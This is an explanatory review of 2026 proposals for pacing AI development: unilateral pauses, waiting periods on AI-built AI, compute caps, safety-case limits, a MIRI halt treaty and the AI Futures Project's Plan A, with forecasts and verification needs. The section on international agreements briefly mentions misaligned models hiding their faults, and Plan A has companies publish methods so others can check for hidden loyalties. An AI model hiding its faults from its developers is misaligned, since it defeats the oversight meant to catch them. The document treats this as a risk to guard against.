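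Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in public expressed fear in private. Nate Soares (2026) reports in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei brought up the resignation that month when a television interviewer asked whether he believed AI could kill all humans. The resignation clearly attracted attention, and it probably hurt Plan C less than the loss of an alignment researcher would have, since Coxon had worked on making models more capable.

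Soares is unsure whether it can be moral to build something so dangerous on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary. By this standard, a company following Plan C should press hard for Plan A in the meantime.

### Stopping first and seeing who follows

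AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The company would resume if others did not follow.

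An advantage of this proposal is that the company can define the pause itself. It knows which of its teams and training runs advance capabilities, so it can start without first negotiating a definition that suits every company. It would then work with other companies and governments to improve the definition. The staff who move to product work could also bring in money, which would help pay for the pause.

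Alexander's preferred bargain among companies looks safer, because no company has to stop until the others do. Irving replies that such a promise is harder to act on than it looks. If Anthropic and OpenAI each promise to stop once the other does, one must still go first, or both could wait forever. Suppose OpenAI then cancels its largest training run but continues with hundreds of smaller experiments. Anthropic has to decide whether this counts as stopping, whether OpenAI is hiding anything, and what OpenAI will do next. Irving doubts that companies will make such a large decision on ambiguous evidence about each other's strategy.

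Irving's own plan needs some of the same evidence, since the company that stops has to judge whether others have followed before it decides to resume. But while everybody is unsure, at least one company has stopped under his plan, whereas under a mutual promise the companies keep racing.

A contributor to the 2023 discussion around *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a halt by a single company or country is not credible without assurances and helps the least responsible developers most. Evaluators working inside a company could provide some assurance by confirming that it had stopped, but they could not prevent rivals from taking advantage of the pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position.

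How bad that is depends on how long the trial lasts. Suppose two companies are level, both 26 weeks ahead of a careless rival, and one stops for four weeks. If the other then joins, the first company is still 22 weeks ahead of the rival, and the two can pause together for that long. If the other refuses, the first company resumes four weeks behind it. If a week of joint pause does as much good as a week of falling behind does harm, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 4/26, or about 15%. The threshold would be lower if the alignment work done during the four-week stop were useful in itself, and higher if a failed attempt made companies less willing to try again.

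Lifland similarly wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing.

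## How much time would a speed limit on AI-built AI buy?

Many people inside the AI companies would like to be able to slow down without stopping. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei and Pachocki signed it. The signatories thought companies might soon need to slow down, but that each faced too much competition to do so alone, and that nobody had the technical or legal means to slow all of them together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company, added that pacing must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

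Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without ending it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely as controlling when developers, in one country or everywhere, build AI above a specified level of capability. Leicht compares it to flattening a curve. He points out that someone who opposes strict safety rules could still support pacing, because slower progress would give institutions more time to adapt on their own. Passing a law, for instance, may soon take longer than building the next generation of AI.

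Most proposals concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research and each better model brings the next one sooner. AI may then improve faster than people can test it. In September, Amodei gave this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down; the other was the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors.

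### What Amodei proposes

In that essay, Amodei set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The second was harder because some of the most useful agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support.

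*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei does not want to ban every use of AI in AI research. Companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and to make their chips do arithmetic more efficiently. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next one, without anybody intervening or understanding what is happening. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it.

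He suggests a waiting period to draw a line between these extremes. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compares this to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from growing out of control.

Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the company's alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

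### Why a 60-day wait costs less than 60 days

The company can continue its research during a waiting period by using its previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that the old model makes research twice as fast as people working alone and the new one makes it three times as fast. In 60 days, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 180. Once it may use the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days. The wait therefore delays the company by 20 days, and six such generations would delay it by about 120 days.

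The general rule is

delay = length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed).

The delay is always shorter than the wait, and is very short if the new model is only slightly better.

| Speed of research with the new model, relative to the old one | Delay from one 60-day wait | Delay from six 60-day waits | Delay from six 14-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days | 33 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times (the example above) | 20 days | 120 days | 28 days |
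| 2 times | 30 days | 180 days | 42 days |
| 5 times | 48 days | 288 days | 67 days |

These totals apply if new models arrive more than 60 days apart. If they arrive closer together, the waits overlap and the total is smaller.

Even so, a wait slows fast progress more than slow progress. Suppose a company improves its models continuously and every improvement has to wait 60 days. If the speed of research would otherwise have doubled every 360 days, it now doubles about every 400, which hardly matters. But if it would have doubled every 30 days, it now doubles every 60. The newest models the company is allowed to use are then always one doubling behind the newest it has, so research runs at half the speed it otherwise would. Amodei's comparison with a control rod is quite good in this respect.

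A company might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of them significantly more capable than the one before. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) closes this loophole by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. The wait would start when the company sent an auditor a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until it ended, the company could use the model only for safety testing, unless the auditor released it to deal with a specific emergency.

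The developer could keep training the same model in the meantime. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought companies would then submit fewer versions for testing and better training methods would accumulate unused. Delaying only the use of the model avoids most of this overhang.

The wait also guarantees time for tests, which may matter more than the delay itself. In the illustration, six generations take about 120 days longer, but evaluators get 60 days with each model before it helps to build another. annawang would start with a wait of about 10 days and perhaps work up to 90, because failures that involve swarms of agents, long tasks or memory take more time to appear. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so it would fit into 90 days but not 60. Fourteen days is enough to repeat known tests, but probably not to discover and understand a new kind of failure.

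### What the forecasting models predict

Two groups have estimated these delays with more realistic assumptions about how AI research speeds up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by just over one month. They say the delays are short for the same reason as in the illustration: research continues with a model that is only slightly behind.

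Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for two earlier milestones: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would fully automate AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI for nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
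| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI for nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

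The figures differ mainly because they measure the delay to different events. Each new generation of AI has to wait, and these waits add up, so later milestones are delayed more than earlier ones. Superintelligence, the last milestone, has the longest delay for a 14-day wait. The 126-day figure for the longer wait is within Lifland's range for white-collar work, but that range also covers waits of up to 90 days.

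Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of takeoff. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe how they set the model's predicted date for AI automating coding. They originally extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would count as full automation. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and how quickly that speed-up is growing. If the model is wrong about how automation feeds back into research, both sets of estimates will probably be wrong in the same direction.

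The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait are also generous. Lifland assumes the wait starts in January 2027, although Congress is very unlikely to pass a law by then. He also assumes it applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models. Each figure is the median of a wide range of outcomes, so the true delay could be much longer or shorter.

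Longer waits seem to delay superintelligence by less per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays it by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by only 2.1, probably because long waits overlap more. Even at the rate of 2.1, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months.

Six weeks without pretraining gains so little time because the later training run can use everything the staff learned in the meantime. A 14-day wait has a larger effect over a whole takeoff because it applies to every new model and slows the loop of AI building AI. Amodei may still be right that six weeks is "very substantial" for Anthropic, whose rivals are only a few months behind, even if it doesn't delay dangerous AI for long.

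Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would add about four months, not the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Four months would still be useful. If takeoff would otherwise last twelve months, safety researchers would have a third more time, and the extra months would come when they had the most informative models to study.

### Limiting computing power instead

A cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research might buy more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Larsen and Dean, who also work at the AI Futures Project, call the estimate rough.

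A cap slows research more than a wait because it takes away most of the resources instead of only the newest model. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable. Cutting that to 15% would leave less than a quarter as much for research. If progress on methods depends equally on labour and experiments, as Cotra assumes, cutting experiments alone by this much would roughly halve the rate of progress. Cutting AI labour in the same proportion as well would reduce the rate to about a quarter of its original level.

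The company could use its spare chips to serve customers or do safety research. This might make a cap easier to accept than a waiting period, which gives a company nothing to sell in return. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of Meta's computing power from research to products even without a cap.

However, somebody has to decide which work counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean propose that companies record every job on their chips, classify the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgement, and publish the totals after an independent audit. They would count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. That is a sensible default, but it would restrict a lot of useful safety research. A company might also train its models on customer usage, so the computing power it spends on serving customers can contribute to research too. Larsen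 and Dean admit that they have no precise definition, and Leicht thinks such limits are fairly easy to game.

The audits would also help with waiting periods. Without them, a company that promised to keep its newest model out of research could break that promise by using chips nobody knew about. The audits therefore seem worth setting up whichever kind of limit governments choose, and companies could start before any law required it.

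### Limits that lift when a model is safe enough

Amodei is less keen on compute caps and would rather block the training or use of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. The strictest version of this rule would make a company stop until outside auditors accepted its safety case. The advantage over a fixed 60-day wait is that safe models could be used sooner and dangerous ones would stay blocked after the 60 days.

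In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that this would fail in practice because nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to say yes. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval.

He also thinks such limits would take effect too late. He compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may not work as well as the driver expects. A company with poor security can do harm before it finishes a dangerous model, because somebody might steal its methods. A promise to stop later is also hard for rivals to believe, because the company hasn't yet given anything up, as it would by slowing down now.

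For now, Westover prefers rules that need no judgement about safety. He suggests that companies use only models at least six months old for AI research, or only models from before 2026. Alternatively, he suggests that governments cap the computing power for such research at 10% of what companies use for it at the end of 2026, or even at zero. These rules would be much stronger than anything Amodei proposes.

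Westover's criticism is convincing as long as safety cases are as weak as they are today. But a fixed rule keeps slowing companies down even if their safety work is going very well, and expires on schedule even if it isn't. It would be reasonable to set a minimum wait for every model and let the government extend it for a model that fails its tests. Amodei's outline includes both, and Leicht would also combine several kinds of limit.

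### What should a limit measure?

A waiting period needs a way to tell which models are significantly more capable, and a limit tied to safety needs a threshold. Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, along with other measurements. Under this proposal, each company would commit not to pass an agreed limit until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI.

Kaplan welcomed the idea and wants to work on shared measures, but he thinks basing a limit on loss has drawbacks that a full system would have to address. Loss is an excellent research tool, and it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, it leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and the much more capable o3 as equals. Companies would also have a reason to put more of their effort into reinforcement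 learning, since the limit would not count it.

Direct tests of ability would avoid this problem, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The tests a speed limit would depend on may stop distinguishing between models just when the differences begin to matter most.

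Another approach is to measure what happens inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures for each. These show more directly than loss does whether people are still in charge of the research. But they depend on how a company classifies its work, and a company could make its share of AI-led research look lower by having staff approve decisions without really considering them. No single measure looks good enough to base a legal limit on, but several together would at least be harder to game.

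### Too small, or harmful?

Critics who want AI development to stop find Amodei's steps almost insulting. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is only offering to slow to 85. If AI that nobody can control is six generations away, he calculates, waiting 14 days per generation would delay it by at most 84 days.

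That figure is higher than the forecasting models' estimates because Häggström deliberately assumes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half as much, so Häggström's case is stronger than he makes it. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence in early 2028 if nobody slows down. A 60-day wait would move that date to about the middle of the year.

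Lifland welcomes the waiting period and thinks even the 14-day version is useful practice, but he would make it longer. His larger disagreement with Amodei is that he expects many years of slowdown to be necessary, whereas Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe good operational practice and moderate caution will be enough. If Lifland and Mowshowitz are right, a four-month delay would help only modestly, however the companies use it.

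Amodei replies that 14 days is only a small first step and that an agency could lengthen the legal wait. He rejects a full stop because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes people can build it safely. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should accept any available delay unconditionally.

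The time a single company would lose by waiting explains Anthropic's reluctance, though it may not excuse it. A wait that looks trivial to critics when every company observes it can still be too long for one company to observe alone. In the earlier illustration, a company loses less than five days per generation with a 14-day wait and 20 days with a 60-day wait. If Anthropic's lead is under a month, as CA23 predicts, two generations with the longer wait would use it up.

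Other critics worry that any slowdown would do harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have a dangerous operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient might die first. By the earlier calculation, a year's delay has to lower the chance of extinction by 0.7 percentage points to be worth the deaths it allows, so a delay of 126 days has to lower it by only about a quarter of a point. Two extra months of testing for every model could plausibly reduce the risk by that much.

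wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would scare investors away. This is a much weaker objection to a waiting period, during which companies could keep training models and selling the ones they have. It might have some force against a strict cap on research, since investors are paying partly for future models.

Amodei acknowledges that delay has a cost. His father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, and he says he feels the urgency personally. But he expects progress to seem fast even with pacing. He responds to the fear that China would overtake a slower America by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrict China's access to chips. Lifland and colleagues add that American pacing would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable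 models to copy and fewer good methods to steal.

In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay AI as good as the top human experts by a year or more. Some forecasters thought that AI companies' voluntary measures might already have delayed it by a month. They expected longer delays to need government action, which they thought more likely after a catastrophe.

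## Does the last stage need an agreement between governments?

Waiting periods and company pauses might provide months of extra time. If Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe will take many years, no plan that companies carry out alone can be enough.

In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, his colleague Kokotajlo explains why it could take so long. Misaligned models may hide their faults, and the design of AI may change several times on the way to superintelligence. After each change, developers may have to stop, reassess and repeat some of the training, and these delays add up. He thinks even ten years would probably be too short for human researchers alone. A billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast might finish in a few years, but someone would first have to make them trustworthy.

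This is a judgement, and Amodei expects much more from an extra year or two. But a country cannot simply choose to take ten years. Researchers at MIRI estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### A treaty to stop

The MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that would close both gaps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

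| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model from before the treaty | Banned |

The ban starts at a low level of training compute, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in August 2025. Scher and colleagues want a safety margin because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

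To stop secret training, the agreement would give countries 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into facilities that inspectors can visit. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies would still own their chips. Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and could rerun some of a company's declared work to check that its declaration was true. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

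Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group small enough to escape inspection could not easily carry out a banned run. But the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in just over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in about a week.

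The treaty therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient, spread it over scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no alternative here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is probably the weakest part of the treaty, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

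Countries that broke the rules would first face sanctions, and if those failed, other countries could take stronger action to disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues accept that a secret state project might still succeed, and that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

### A deal to go slowly

The AI Futures Project would let AI keep improving under supervision. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this proposal, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander also uses the name Plan A for the global pause he prefers.

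The two countries reach a deal in 2029. They forbid an intelligence explosion and raise the permitted level of AI capability together, step by step. Companies publish how they train their models and try to align them, so everyone can look for dangerous methods and hidden loyalties. Publishing also lets other companies and countries catch up, which the AI Futures Project wants because it fears that a tiny group could otherwise control the only superintelligences. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses when AI is about as good as the top human experts. These systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres for as long as the work takes.

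Some chips would escape the inspectors. Alexander, who helped with the writing, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. He adds that arms-control agreements tend to break down eventually, so the countries should finish what they want to do within a decade or two.

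Under Plan A, if America or China cheats, the other destroys the cheater's computing power. America would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular coded permission from the rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had proposed a looser form of deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. Plan A instead has both sides agree to be vulnerable and put their data centres where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

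Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the plan could make a breakdown far more dangerous. While the deal holds back software, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. This is a very large compute overhang. Davidson assumes that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, puts the slowdown from a tenfold *reduction* at between 3.5 and 8 times. If the effect is the same in both directions, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take this long after a breakdown:

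| Speed-up from ten times the computing power | Breakdown in 2033 | Breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

Such a long extrapolation can't be trusted to the hour. But even the slowest case leaves governments very little time to respond, so the threat of destruction has to work.

Davidson doubts that it would. A country that caught its rival cheating would have to give up its own data centres as well, since the rival would retaliate. To prevent quick rebuilding, both would also have to lose their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. A president who hesitated for a few days might be too late. Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall, but would start by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. He accepts that this is probably a less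 safe way to make AI more capable, but governments could add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to give them up.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. Someone on the plan's side replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present, and invited better ideas. The MIRI treaty has a simpler rule, under which the limits stay where they are unless both countries agree to a lasting change. That rule suits a halt, but not a plan that needs both countries to approve each step forward.

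The AI Futures Project estimates a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen. If it does, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### What restraint would cost

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further progress "green-lighting". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expects green-lighting to be harder, because an international body that judged whether a system was safe might need to see each country's secrets. Governments could postpone this problem by starting with a halt, but if some development continued despite the halt, they might soon have to decide how to go forward.

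Carlsmith criticises people who admit that humanity might need a long delay to survive, yet oppose any means of delaying. He says that if the delay is needed, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He is most confident about "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to stop before anyone is sure that stopping is necessary. This is much easier to defend than an immediate halt, because a government can gain that ability without using it.

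He also takes the costs seriously. A slowdown would delay the benefits of safe superintelligence for people alive today, and its protection of civilisation against other dangers. A careful country might lose ground to an authoritarian one, and an international system might concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran it. A badly managed slowdown could also cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

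People would lose less by waiting under Plan A, where AI could still double the size of the economy every year, than under the MIRI treaty, where general-purpose AI would stop improving. A problem with both plans is that they would give China an advantage. Scher and colleagues admit that their MIRI treaty gives up America's lead. Davidson points out that Plan A lets China nearly catch up in computing power and learn all the best methods, so China would be in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres.

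The risk of concentrated power is harder to weigh because a race also concentrates power. Scher and colleagues expect that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, when people will be using it for almost all their activities. The plan limits the strongest privacy protection, under which companies keep no record of what users ask, to 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion H100s' worth without that protection. The reply is that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under a race. But a government that already had the access could drop the privacy rules.

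An earlier halt would need less surveillance. As long as existing models are too weak to do dangerous research, inspectors mainly need to check that nobody is training a new one. Once dangerous models exist, inspectors also have to check what people use them for.

### Is agreement easier once the danger is clear?

Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and sees many precedents for efforts on the necessary scale. Byrnes, in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, expects that the temptation to sprint will make delay harder.

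A simple game shows how each could be right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to describe how supporters of racing see the choice, though they reject that view themselves.

| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival stops | Your payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

With these numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Now suppose both governments come to believe that any race could cause a disaster for everyone, and each counts this as a loss of 1.5 to both sides whenever either one races. Racing against a rival that has stopped is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 for both stopping. Racing against a rival that is also racing is worth 0.5, still better than the −1.5 for stopping alone. Each government would therefore stop if it were sure that the other had stopped.

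Clearer evidence of danger makes the loss larger, which helps Carlsmith's case. But the prize for winning may also grow as superintelligence gets closer. If the prize rose from 4 to 5, racing against a rival that had stopped would be worth 3.5, and each side would want to cheat again. So the dispute is partly about whether the loss will grow faster than the prize. Even if it does, neither government can safely stop without knowing what the other is doing.

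Waiting also makes compliance harder to check. Scher and colleagues expect more chips to spread around the world and secret state facilities to become more likely. Governments might therefore become willing to make an agreement just as checking compliance becomes impractical.

China may not feel it needs a deal either. The AI Futures Project expects China to want one because it is losing the race. But *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. The reply is that whichever side is behind will have more reason to want a deal.

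### What governments agreed to in 2026

Events in autumn 2026 give both sides some support. On 29 September, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

After a summit with China in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Voice of America reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

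Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the magazine Reason, Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

| Event | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December; minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 | Nobody by law; the companies' commitments are voluntary |
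| US–China talks in September | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Neither country has to limit its AI |
| US–China talks in November | Unspecified guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions | Nobody in writing, as far as the public knows |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | An end to superintelligence projects and a pause in advanced AI development | Nobody yet; if it became law, developers under American jurisdiction |

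In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A year later, their presidents were discussing guardrails and Congress had a bill to consider. So far, growing alarm seems to have made talks easier, but none of these measures limits training runs, and AI companies reported faster progress throughout. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help a bill, though Trump would still have to sign it.

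### What has to exist before a deal

A binding agreement depends above all on verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends monitoring computing power because advanced AI requires it and large data centres are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, without new technology, if governments let them in. Scher and colleagues think that countries could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks.

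It will take longer to build devices that show what chips are doing without exposing a company's or an army's secrets.

| What has to be ready | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Basic on-chip controls, less secure but perhaps usable | Months | Scher and colleagues, from an earlier study |
| On-chip controls that could resist a capable state | 2 to 5 years | Scher and colleagues, from the same study |
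| Adding such controls to existing chips, if inspectors already track them | 1 to 2 years | Scher and colleagues |
| Monitoring equipment for Plan A's data centres | 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, also concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Money is a minor obstacle, since 80,000 Hours reports that the first equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

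These estimates all depend on someone starting the work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government and industry to set up a joint verification consortium, with hardware for testing, prize competitions and one fully verifiable data centre. The US could do all of this before reaching any agreement with China.

If Lifland and colleagues are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, even equipment that could be ready in one or two years may come too late. An agreement made in the endgame would then have to begin with inspectors living at the data centres. Under the MIRI treaty, if inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. This could be very expensive, but governments could do it with the technology they have now.
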